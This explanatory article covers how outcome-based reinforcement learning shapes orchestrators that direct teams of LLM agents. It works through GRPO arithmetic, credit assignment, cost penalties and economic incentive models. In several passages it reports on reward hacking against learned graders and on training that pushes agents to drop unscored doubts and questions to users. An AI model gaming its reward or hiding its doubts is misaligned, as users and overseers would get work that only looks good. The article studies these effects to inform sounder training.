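# How training on final answers shapes collaboration between AI agents

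## What is a learned coordination policy, and what is it rewarded for?

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task in steps, writing text, running code and calling other software. Developers now often set several agents on one task, so that one can write a draft and another can check it. In many recent systems, another model, called the orchestrator, directs the team. It picks which agent acts next, gives that agent a subtask, controls what it may read and ends the work. The agents that carry out the subtasks are called workers.

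At first people wrote the rules for directing agents by hand, as fixed pipelines in which a planner always handed over to a coder. Newer orchestrators learn a coordination policy from experience, which is a rule that maps the current state of a task to the orchestrator's next decision. In an early example, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a "puppeteer" to pick one agent at a time (*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*). Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained the Conductor, a small model, to write a whole plan of work for larger ones (*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*). Industry works at a bigger scale. According to Zhang (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot reported training an orchestrator that can direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 coordinated steps (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through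 Orchestration Traces*).

These orchestrators learn mainly from whether the team's final answer passed a check, sometimes with a penalty for the computation used. People usually want more from a team than an answer that passes. This training pushes a team towards ways of working that end in checkable answers, and it can remove collaboration that helped but wasn't rewarded.

### One coding problem

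Take a programming exercise: given a list of numbers, count the unbroken stretches that contain as many different values as the whole list does. For the list 1, 3, 1, 2, 2 the answer is four. Nielsen and colleagues show the Conductor splitting this exercise between two models, one to devise an efficient algorithm and one to write it in Python with the first model's answer in view. Add a tester, and a run of the team could go like this:

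| Step | Worker | Instruction | What the worker may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Devise an efficient way to count the stretches | The exercise |
| 2 | Coder | Write the plan as a Python program | The exercise, the plan |
| 3 | Tester | Find lists on which this program gives a wrong count | The exercise, the program |
| 4 | Coder | Repair the fault in the test report | The exercise, the program, the report |
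| 5 | None | Stop and hand in the program | |

The orchestrator could have made any of these decisions differently. On an easier exercise, calling the planner would be unnecessary. A tester told to "review this program" might return a paragraph of approval, whereas the instruction in the table asks for lists that make the program fail. Because the tester can't read the plan, a misreading in the plan is less likely to carry over into the tests. If the orchestrator had stopped after step 2, the team would have submitted a faulty program. A recurring arrangement of calls, such as draft, test and repair, is called an interaction pattern. In another common pattern, several workers attempt the exercise separately and then vote.

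*Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Liu and Xiong, 2026) defines the choice exactly. After *k* worker outputs, the orchestrator either stops or picks one of *M* workers and a subset of the *k* earlier outputs for that worker to read, which gives *M* × 2^*k* + 1 options. A team of three workers has 13 options after two outputs and 49 after four. The Conductor also writes the instructions, so its options have no practical limit. Labelling the best option at every point by hand would be slow and the labels would be open to dispute, which is one reason to learn from results instead.

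Researchers have given less attention to the decision of when to stop than to the other decisions. Zhang surveyed work up to May 2026 and found no method that explicitly trained it, although the puppeteer's policy could already select an agent whose only job was to end the run. In Liu and Xiong's formulation, from November 2026, stopping is an ordinary action with the same reward as the others.

### How the policy learns

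Developers train the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Its policy is a set of probabilities for the decisions it can make. On the exercise above, it might call the planner first in 60 percent of runs and go straight to the coder in the others, so repeated attempts at the same exercise can differ. Developers score the result of each complete run, called a rollout, then adjust the orchestrator's parameters to make the decisions in high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in low-scoring rollouts less probable. They repeat the cycle on other exercises. They usually leave the workers unchanged, which Zhang describes as the cheapest and most common arrangement in practice.

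"High-scoring" needs a yardstick, because on an easy exercise nearly every run passes. A widespread answer is to compare each rollout only with other rollouts on the same exercise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a single reasoning model, describes this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), with 16 attempts per question. Nielsen and colleagues apply the same formula to the Conductor:

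advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose three of the team's eight rollouts on the list exercise pass. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. The advantage is (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or +1.29, for a passing rollout and (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or −0.77, for a failing one. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation gives +1.21 and −0.72.) The update raises the probability of the decisions in the three passing rollouts and lowers it for those in the five failing ones, weighting each change by the rollout's advantage. A clipping rule dampens large changes within one update.

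Because the formula divides by the spread, a rollout's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group, not on the size of the reward. The Conductor earns 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for a wrong one in the proper format, and with three passes in eight its advantages are again +1.29 and −0.77. If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the exercise, however well or badly the workers cooperated. If only one rollout passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success strongly affects the policy whether it came from good teamwork or luck.

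*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. So if the coder ignored the plan and passed anyway, the decision to call the planner still gets +1.29. If the tester found a real fault and the coder failed to fix it, the decision to call the tester gets −0.77. These errors should mostly average out over enough rollouts, since helpful calls will appear more often in runs that pass, but it's unclear how many rollouts that takes. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each decision or agent contributed to the final reward.

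### What the score covers

A verifier is the procedure that scores a result. It may be an answer key, a judging model or a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. An outcome reward depends only on the team's final result, while a process reward scores something along the way, such as a step, a message or a decision.

Many designs reward both the final answer and the steps toward it. In *PFedMA* (2026), the orchestrator gets +1 or −1 for the final answer, plus a reward after each round that reflects progress and the cost of calling an agent. *PFedMA* measures progress by comparing the team's provisional answer with the answer key, so even the round-by-round reward depends partly on the answer. *E³-Orch* (2026) ties its reward slightly less to the answer by separately rewarding the completeness of the plan.

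If the reward includes no penalty for computation, training on average neither encourages nor discourages a call that leaves the chance of passing unchanged, so the frequency of such calls drifts. With a penalty, a call must raise the chance of passing enough to offset the computation it uses. Liu and Xiong subtract a penalty from the task score in proportion to the number of tokens used (the word fragments that models read and write), and they train with two rates, 0.076 and 1 per 32,768 tokens. At the lower rate, a review that uses 3,000 tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by about 0.7 percentage points to break even. At the higher rate, it must add about 9.2 points. A reviewer whose benefits don't show up in the task score therefore only lowers the reward.

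Whatever the mixture, training maximises a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Someone who commissions the list program wants it to be correct on every list and easy for a colleague to maintain. Unit tests check only some of the possible lists and don't measure how easy the code is to maintain. Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target, applies to all proxy objectives.

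### Why designers use final-answer checks anyway

There are good reasons to reward agents for the final answer. A set of unit tests runs automatically, costs little and gives a result that is hard to dispute. Two experienced programmers will seldom disagree about whether the program returned four, though they may well disagree about whether the planner helped. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it.

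The obvious alternative is a learned model that grades answers or steps, but such models have a poor record under heavy training. DeepSeek did not use them for its reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model under training finds outputs that score well without being good, and that retraining the graders would have required more computing and complicated the process. For general requests, which have no answer key, DeepSeek did use learned graders of helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

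The case for final-answer rewards is weaker for teams in one respect, because checking an answer takes little computation but producing it takes a lot. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) makes this objection, calling the reward sparse and computationally demanding because each score requires running the whole system. It instead uses a judging model to score each orchestrator decision against a rubric. Even with small models as workers, Liu and Xiong used about 170 million tokens on one complete run of their method on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises.

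Checking is useful work, so a preference for checkable patterns is not in itself a fault. DeepSeek's first experimental model, R1-Zero, received reward only for correct final answers in the right format. Nobody taught R1-Zero to check itself, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model began to verify its steps and try alternatives while its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Nielsen and colleagues similarly saw verification steps appear in the Conductor's plans. If training on answers fills a team with testers, its users may be getting what they would have asked for, but there is still the question of what the testers displaced.

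### Unmeasured value and uncredited contribution

Useful collaboration can disappear under this kind of training for two quite different reasons.

A message between agents may have unmeasured value, which is value that the score does not reflect. Suppose the tester warns that the exercise doesn't specify what to do with an empty list, and none of the unit tests include one. The warning is useful but doesn't change the score. R1-Zero is a single-model example. Its reward covered correctness and formatting tags but not readability, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower performance in exchange.

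Another possibility is uncredited contribution, where collaboration would have raised the score but training did not attribute the gain to it. Liu and Xiong found a clear case in a coding team. A test-and-repair step is useful only once a program exists, so its value depends on an earlier decision. When they credited each decision separately, the resulting orchestrator never proposed the step and called a second programmer instead. It scored 17 percentage points lower on their version of MBPP than an orchestrator whose training also credited pairs of decisions.

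These two problems need different fixes. When a contribution goes uncredited, the designer can leave the score as it is and either improve credit assignment or try the pattern often enough for its effect to show. When the score doesn't measure a contribution's value, even perfect credit assignment won't help, because "what cannot be measured as a reward cannot be assigned as credit", as Zhang puts it. The tester's warning added nothing to the score, so it would correctly receive no credit, and if calls were penalized, training would eliminate the tester sooner. The designer then has to change what the verifier measures or protect the behaviour with a rule outside the reward. Adding a bonus for testing when the problem is actually credit assignment also does harm, because it rewards tests whether or not they catch anything.

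A piece of collaboration can both go uncredited and have value the score doesn't measure. A test report, for example, may improve the program and also show its owner something the unit tests don't check. A rough way to tell these apart is to restore the missing pattern by hand and run the team many times. If the final score rises, the pattern's contribution was going uncredited. If the score doesn't change but the people who use the results are better off, the pattern's value was unmeasured. If neither changes, the pattern was probably not worth keeping.

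## What can a correct final answer fail to measure?

The tester's warning about an empty list helped the team without changing its score. The same exercise includes other examples of such help, and verifiers differ in how much of each they detect. In the table, the answer key contains only the correct count, the unit tests run the submitted program, and the judging model reads whatever the team submits.

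| What collaboration can provide | Example | Answer key | Unit tests | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated assumption | The planner notes that it treats 2 and 2.0 as the same value | No | No, though a test may expose a wrong assumption | Yes, if the note reaches the submission and the rubric asks for it |
| A reported doubt | The coder suspects that the program is too slow for very long lists | No | No | Sometimes, but it may mark the doubt down as hedging |
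| Notes to build on | The coder explains why an obvious shortcut fails | No | No | Partly: clarity, but not later usefulness |
| An audit trail | A log shows which test led to which repair | No | No | Only if it also receives the log |
| Robustness when a worker fails | A second coder takes over when the first returns nothing | Only if workers fail during training | Only if workers fail during training | Only if workers fail during training |
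| A question to the user | "Should an empty list count as zero?" | No, and the run fails | No, and the run fails | Depends on the rubric |

Developers can easily include robustness in the score by making worker agents fail on purpose during training. Final-answer scoring handles questions to the user worst, because a run that stops to ask one submits no program and fails every test. Training therefore discourages asking. A model used as a judge can assess the widest range of qualities, but it can't easily tell an accurate log from a plausible but inaccurate one.

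METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how much unit tests miss in real software. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Some rejections were for style or project standards. Others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem, which are ordinary errors that better tests could catch. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025. The maintainers judged only code, so the study doesn't measure any doubts or questions the agents might raise.

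### How a cost penalty removes useful calls

Suppose the reward is accuracy minus λ times cost, where λ (lambda) sets the price of computation in units of accuracy. Dang and colleagues trained the puppeteer on a reward of this kind. Take one call that the orchestrator could add to a run and hold the rest of the run fixed. If the call raises the chance of a correct answer by *g* and costs *c*, it changes the expected reward by

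*g* − λ*c*

As with Liu and Xiong's token penalty, the call breaks even when *g* equals λ*c*. Now let *u* stand for everything the call is worth to the user that the verifier doesn't score, in the same units as accuracy. If λ*c* is a fair price for the computation, the call's true net value is

*g* + *u* − λ*c*

The first expression omits the unscored value *u*, so training removes a worthwhile call whenever λ*c* falls between *g* and *g* + *u*.

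Suppose a call to the tester adds 0.01 to accuracy, carries a penalty of 0.02, and is worth 0.10 to the user in unscored ways. The call changes the reward by 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so training drops it, even though its net value is 0.01 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.09. Training would drop it even if the unscored value were 10. Training would also keep a call that adds 0.03 to accuracy but does 0.10 of unscored harm, because that call raises the reward by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01.

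Setting λ to zero removes the penalty but doesn't protect the call to the tester. The tester's gain of 0.01 now counts slightly in its favour, but training neither encourages nor discourages a call that has no effect on accuracy, so its frequency can drift. A limit on steps can still crowd out both kinds of call. Dang and colleagues allowed four steps per run by default. If the tester takes a step in which another worker would have added 0.03, choosing the tester lowers expected accuracy by 0.02. The limit therefore acts as a penalty on each call, equal to the gain from the best call it displaces.

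Agents still give some help that the final-answer score doesn't measure. The orchestrator may call a tester because it catches faults, and the tester's report may also mention doubts. An untrained worker that habitually lists its assumptions will probably keep doing so. But an orchestrator that writes its own instructions can reduce this help, because "return only the failing list" uses fewer tokens than an open request for comments.

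Assigning credit more accurately doesn't reward a tester for reporting doubts either. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing a team's score by Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages how much the score rises when an agent joins each possible combination of the others. Under this rule, an agent whose presence never changes the score receives zero, and that includes a tester that only reports doubts.

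### What economists found about pay

Employers face a similar problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure.

In the model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. Effort on the tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, brings the employer a benefit *B* and costs the worker *C*. The employer can't observe effort directly, only noisy signals of it, and pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. The worker dislikes risk and chooses the efforts that give the best balance of pay, effort and risk. The employer sets α with that response in mind. When the employer can measure only the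 first task and the worker still puts some effort into both, the best rate is

α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) ÷ (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on each task, *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the noise in the measurement. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as effort on it rises, and *C*₁₂ describes how effort on one task changes the burden of adding effort to the other. The tasks are substitutes that compete for the worker's attention when *C*₁₂ is positive, and complements that make each other easier when it is negative. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these interactions between tasks to the dependencies between different qualities of an AI model's output.

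If measurement is exact, the denominator is 1, and if *B*₁, *B*₂ and *C*₂₂ also equal 1, the formula reduces to α₁ = 1 − *C*₁₂. When the tasks are independent, *C*₁₂ is 0 and the employer should pay the full rate of 1. When work on one task makes the other harder, with *C*₁₂ at 0.5, the rate falls to 0.5, because a higher rate for test scores would draw too much effort from everything else. When work on one task makes the other easier, with *C*₁₂ at −0.5, the rate rises to 1.5.

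Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. The burden on the builder depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on speed takes an hour away from care. Suppose the job is worthless without some care, and the builder is content to do a certain amount of work unprompted. With any bonus for speed, the builder then puts all the effort into speed. Under a fixed wage, the builder is willing to divide the work as the owner asks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this is the better contract even for a builder who doesn't mind risk. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that the builder will do some good work without a bonus.

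### Where the comparison with employees holds

A coordination policy has no wage, no aversion to risk and no preference for less work. The advice to weaken the bonus also doesn't carry over directly, because halving every reward under GRPO leaves the advantages unchanged. The nearest equivalent is to train for fewer steps, as DeepSeek did with its learned graders, or to penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point. The habits a model brings from earlier training correspond to the builder's goodwill.

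Scarcity does carry over, because calls, tokens and steps are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar result without wages or tastes. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. Every attribute uses up a shared resource. The paper proves that if optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resource to raise an included one and score higher.

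Their example is a feed of recommended posts with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100, and their sum is the total value. An even split gives 5 to each, for a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others go to zero, for a total of about 14.1. The proxy has gone from 10 to 14.1 while the true value has fallen by nearly a third. (A proxy needn't do damage to fail: El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate cases where pushing a measure further is merely useless from cases where it is harmful.)

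Real training stops well short of that limit. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents that are only partly influenced by the evaluator's score. It replaces effort with a finite budget of computation and assumes only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a mixture of that score and the designer's real goals. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable but only one is scored, the two parts of the mixture have equal weight, and each quality grows with the square root of the computation spent on it. The agent then spends 80% of its computation on the scored quality and 20% on the other, although an even split would be ideal.

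Wang and Huang conclude that such neglect is inevitable under any method of training, but their model does not support so strong a conclusion for teams. They assume that each quality depends only on the resources devoted to it, which is often untrue in collaboration. A coder's note on why a shortcut fails may help the tester now and a maintainer next year, so a reward for passing tests encourages work that helps both. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two uses of the note are complements. The narrower prediction for a trained team is that benefits requiring their own calls or tokens are at risk, while by-products of work that raises the score are fairly safe.

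Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation falls behind as systems grow. Each pair of tools that interact adds at least one possible failure, such as a bad handover, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. The number of pairs of workers grows the same way, from three in a team of three to 4,950 in a team of 100. But most of those pairs never exchange a message, and one end-to-end test can cover many handovers at once.

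### Choosing tasks because they can be checked

The choice of training tasks excludes some kinds of collaboration, because training against a verifier requires tasks whose answers can be checked. *Writing-Zero* (2025) notes that the method has worked best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where simple rules can mark an answer right or wrong.

Requiring results that tests can check excludes some kinds of work from software benchmarks. According to the research group Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes from Python projects, kept only accepted changes that also modified the project's tests. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from project histories that leaves out changes to documentation alone, changes to formatting and any reorganisation of code that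 didn't alter its behaviour. Leaving these out was reasonable, since no test could tell whether such changes had succeeded. But a team might also work together on explaining code and tidying it for the next person.

OpenAI points out that these tasks came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the written problem, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. Benchmark builders try to fix this by making each task self-contained, which gives an agent little reason to ask questions. An orchestrator trained only on such tasks could learn that asking questions never helps, and then carry that habit to a vague request from a real user, where one question would save an afternoon of work.

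The most relevant controlled experiment so far on whether habits carry over in this way concerns single models. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They kept the training algorithm fixed and varied the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies learned from a verifier that compared final answers with a reference. Others learned from a reward model, a grader trained on human preferences that sees no reference answer. The researchers then tested the copies on mathematics and on two sets of open-ended requests, for which a judging model compared the copies' responses with another model's.

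| Training | MATH500 (% correct) | AlpacaEval 2 (% of comparisons won) | Arena-Hard (% of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects with a verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Chat requests with a reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat with a reward model, then mathematics with a verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

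Training on checkable answers improved the model a good deal on both sets of open-ended requests, but left it far behind the copy trained on chat. Training on more checkable questions didn't close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many won 30.3 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The last row comes closest to testing whether later training makes a model lose habits it learned from chat. After a later round of training on mathematics, the chat-trained model scored nine points lower on AlpacaEval 2 and no lower on Arena-Hard. When the later round used questions from many subjects, the drop on AlpacaEval 2 was under one point.

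The comparison somewhat favours the reward model, because it and the judge both stand in for human preference. Yin and colleagues repeated part of the test with a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the scores fell, but their order stayed the same. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained model scored 21.9 percent and the one trained on mathematics scored 8.9 percent. The researchers tested single responses from small models, so the experiment doesn't show whether an orchestrator stops asking questions or passing on doubts. But the results make it unsafe to assume that training on checkable work will also produce good collaboration on open-ended work.

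Developers can also mix the two kinds of task. When Yin and colleagues replaced half the mathematics prompts with chat prompts and scored everything with the reward model, the mathematics results held steady and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 19.7 points. The drawback is that this method relies on a learned grader, which carries a risk of reward hacking. DeepSeek limited the use of its own learned grader because of that risk.

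### Would a broader measure of success be enough?

Defenders of outcome rewards can reasonably reply that notes, warnings and stated assumptions are useful because of their later effects. A misread request leads to rework, and a missing explanation slows down the next change. Making the task longer and counting these later results would therefore measure most of the value that is now missed, without anyone having to decide in advance which messages are good.

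Pan and colleagues provide some of the best support for this view. They arranged real changes to 50 software projects into 100 sequences of three tasks. Coding agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from their own. Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. When all the tests from earlier tasks had to pass too, the gap grew to 14 points. Most of the damage came from failures already in the code. Two-thirds of the projects that agents inherited from themselves already failed earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed all of those tests, and the next task wasn't already solved, the disadvantage disappeared. In that setting, rerunning the tests from every earlier task caught nearly everything that mattered to the next agent.

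In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from existing projects and had agents rewrite them, keeping only rewrites that passed the same tests as the human originals. An agent then attempted a further task on each version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it did worse on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of code complexity generally didn't explain the difference. Small changes in how the code validated its input and handled errors explained it better.

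Differences between the two studies may explain this. The reference changes in Pan and colleagues' sequences are small, with a median of 17 lines in one file, while Patel and colleagues found their largest average gap on reorganising code (8.2 points) and their smallest on fixing bugs (4.1). But even Patel and colleagues' less favourable result helps the case for outcome rewards, because they detected the hidden weakness with an ordinary test score on the next task.

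Other benchmarks suggest how work might be measured over a longer period. In Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026), agents extend their own programs through three to eight rounds of new requirements, and tests from earlier rounds still apply. The best of 15 models, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8 percent of the checkpoints. In 77 percent of the sequences, complexity also became more concentrated in functions that were already complex. In *SWE-CI* (2026), an "architect" agent and a "programmer" agent maintain a project for up to 20 rounds, and the score gives later rounds more weight when a parameter, γ, exceeds 1. This choice of time horizon can change which system looks best. As γ rises, the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models climb the ranking and the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models fall.

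Designers would have to build a later consequence into training for each benefit in the opening table. Notes would affect the score if a fresh worker had to continue from them without seeing the earlier conversation. Questions would affect it if a simulated user had a preference that the request left out and wrong guesses lowered the score. Reported doubts would affect it if someone could act on them before the result counted. These additions make training more expensive. A sequence of three tasks takes roughly three times as much computation per final reward as a single task, and it puts more decisions between a helpful message and the resulting reward.

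Rare events are even harder to measure. Suppose the tester's 0.10 of unscored value comes from preventing a loss of 10 in one run out of 100. A group of eight rollouts has a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent, chance of including at least one such event, so more than nine groups in ten contain no evidence that the warning matters. Designers could stage the event more often, but only if they anticipated it.

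Human reviewers could assess what nobody thought to simulate, but they are slow and inconsistent. When METR had the maintainers review human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68 percent. Some collaboration also has value that no later task would reveal. A bank that refuses a loan may owe the applicant an explanation of how its agents reached the decision. That explanation is worth having even if the decision was right and nobody ever builds on it. A longer task won't measure its value unless someone includes the explanation in the scoring criteria.

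## Why can training miss collaboration that would raise the score?

Uncredited contributions would still be a problem even if the score measured everything people want from a team. In the coding run described earlier, the trainer has to divide credit for one pass between an early plan and a late repair, and between the tester that found the fault and the coder that fixed it. It also has to divide credit among the orchestrator's decisions to call the tester, to hide the plan from it and to stop after the repair. These divisions overlap. If the orchestrator had never called the tester, the coder would have had no report to act on.

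### One result for a long run

Zhang surveys orchestration traces, which are records of every call and message in a team's run. Zhang argues that when every decision in a run shares the same final reward, the signal about any single decision becomes harder to tell apart from noise as runs get longer. The argument is informal, and Zhang leaves open how fast this effect, called credit diffusion, happens.

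Suppose a run contains *n* independent yes-or-no decisions, the orchestrator says yes to each half the time, and each shifts the chance of passing by the same amount *g*. Each decision contributes *g*²/4 to the variance of the pass-or-fail score, which can't exceed 1/4. So *n* × *g*²/4 is at most 1/4, which means *g* is at most 1/√*n*. With 100 such decisions, none can shift the pass rate by more than 10 percentage points. With 1,500, the number of coordinated steps that Moonshot reported, the limit is 2.6 points. The number of runs needed to detect an effect grows in proportion to 1/*g*², so it grows at least as fast as the number of decisions.

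Real runs can be easier to learn from than this, because a few decisions may matter far more than the rest. But they are also long. Zhang's survey of credit assignment cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that agents trained with one score per run settled into repetitive behaviour, because the signal was too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones.

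Credit diffusion slows learning but doesn't push it in the wrong direction. The noise it adds averages out over enough runs, provided those runs include the comparison the trainer needs.

### The branch that never ran

At each point, the orchestrator either calls a worker or doesn't, so a run shows the result of only one of those choices. Zhang also observes that a trainer can't determine the effect of the call from ordinary training runs unless both choices sometimes occur from the same starting point or the trainer makes extra assumptions.

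Comparing runs that call a tester with runs that don't can make the tester look harmful even when it helps. Suppose half the coder's drafts are sound and half are weak. The tester raises the pass rate from 90 to 92 percent for sound drafts and from 40 to 50 percent for weak ones. Because weak drafts gain more, the orchestrator calls the tester on 90 percent of them and on only 10 percent of sound drafts. Runs with the tester then pass 54 percent of the time and runs without it pass 85 percent of the time, because most runs with the tester started from weak drafts.

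Reinforcement learning largely avoids this mistake, because on average its update compares calling the tester with not calling it at the same point in the run. But the comparison weakens as one branch becomes rare. If the orchestrator makes the call with probability π, the expected push on that decision is proportional to

π(1 − π) × (pass rate with the call − pass rate without it)

At π = 0.5 the first factor is 0.25. At π = 0.02 it is about 0.02, so the push is roughly a thirteenth as strong, and 85 percent of groups of eight rollouts don't include the call at all. An orchestrator that has nearly stopped calling a worker therefore learns very little about whether the worker is any good. If the worker improves later, or the tasks change so that its help matters more, the orchestrator may not learn to call it more often.

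Zhang's survey of credit assignment does prove a related result with a small example. The orchestrator calls the tester in half of the runs, exactly when some condition missing from the logs is true, and every run passes. In one world, the runs with the tester would have failed without it, and the other runs would have passed either way. Calling the tester then adds half a pass per run on average. In another world, the runs with the tester would have passed anyway, and the tester would have made the other runs fail. Calling it then removes half a pass per run on average. Both worlds produce identical logs, so no analysis of the logs can establish even whether the tester helps or harms.

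The solution is to restore the same point in a run and try both branches. Zhang proves that the average difference between the branches is then an unbiased estimate of the call's effect, as long as everything after the branch follows the same rules. The restored point must include files, software and any other hidden state, because feeding the old conversation back to a model doesn't recreate them. Researchers have tried such estimates, called counterfactual credit, on teams, with results described later.

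### Two changes that help only together

Some useful collaboration scores badly even when both branches occur often enough to compare. Suppose the coding team could add two workers. A profiler measures which parts of the program are slow, and a tuner reads the profiler's output and rewrites those parts. A profile that nobody reads wastes a step, and a tuner without a profile sometimes breaks a program that worked. These invented pass rates make the problem plain:

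| | No tuner | Tuner |
|---|---|---|
| **No profiler** | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| **Profiler** | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Let *q* be the probability that the orchestrator calls the tuner. Adding the profiler loses 0.02 when the tuner is absent and gains 0.22 when it is present, so its average effect is

−0.02 × (1 − *q*) + 0.22 × *q* = 0.24*q* − 0.02

This is negative whenever *q* is below 1/12, or about 8.3 percent. The same calculation applies to adding the tuner. If the orchestrator starts by calling each of them in 5 percent of runs, independently, calling either one appears to lower the pass rate by 0.008, so training makes both calls rarer. As it does, the average pass rate rises from 0.5986 to 0.60. The training curve would show a small improvement and no sign that the team could have reached 0.80.

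Accurate credit doesn't prevent this. At a *q* of 5 percent, calling the profiler really does lower the pass rate, and measuring it over more runs wouldn't change that. The outcome depends on the starting point. If both workers had started at 10 percent, each would have appeared to add 0.004, and training would have made both more common.

An orchestrator that remembers what it has already done is more likely to learn to use the profiler and the tuner together. It can decide separately whether to call the tuner in runs where the profiler has already reported, and in those runs the tuner adds 22 points. Each such run trains it to call the tuner after the profiler, which in turn raises the scores it gets when it calls the profiler. It has to learn this before training stops it from calling the profiler at all. Starting with more varied behaviour, or deliberately keeping some variety during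 training, gives it more time to do so.

### Giving credit to pairs of decisions

Liu and Xiong analyse this trap and propose a training method that looks for pairs, interaction-aware policy optimisation (IAPO). They start from an exact formula for how much a new policy improves on the old one. Let ρ₁ be the new probability of the first decision in a run divided by its old probability, and ρ₂ the same ratio for the next decision. A run with these two decisions becomes ρ₁ρ₂ times as likely, and the change splits into

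ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 = (ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + (ρ₁ − 1)(ρ₂ − 1)

Multiplying each part by the reward and averaging over old runs gives the effect of changing each decision alone, plus the effect of their interaction. Longer runs add a term for every pair of decisions, every group of three, and so on. Liu and Xiong prove that the terms add up exactly to the improvement, as long as the new policy makes no decision that the old one never made.

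Standard methods keep only the single-decision terms. In the profiler example, with both workers starting at 5 percent, the terms are:

| Rise in both probabilities | Single-decision terms | Pair term | Total change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.00016 | +0.00002 | −0.00014 |
| 10 points | −0.0016 | +0.0024 | +0.0008 |
| 95 points (always call both) | −0.0152 | +0.2166 | +0.2014 |

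The single-decision terms grow in proportion to the step, and the pair term grows with its square. The pair term hardly matters for a tiny step, which is why Liu and Xiong can show that the standard objective has the correct gradient, meaning that it gives the right direction for an infinitesimal change. But the objective lacks the curvature, which is how that direction changes further along. Here a joint move raises the score only if both probabilities rise by more than about 6.7 points.

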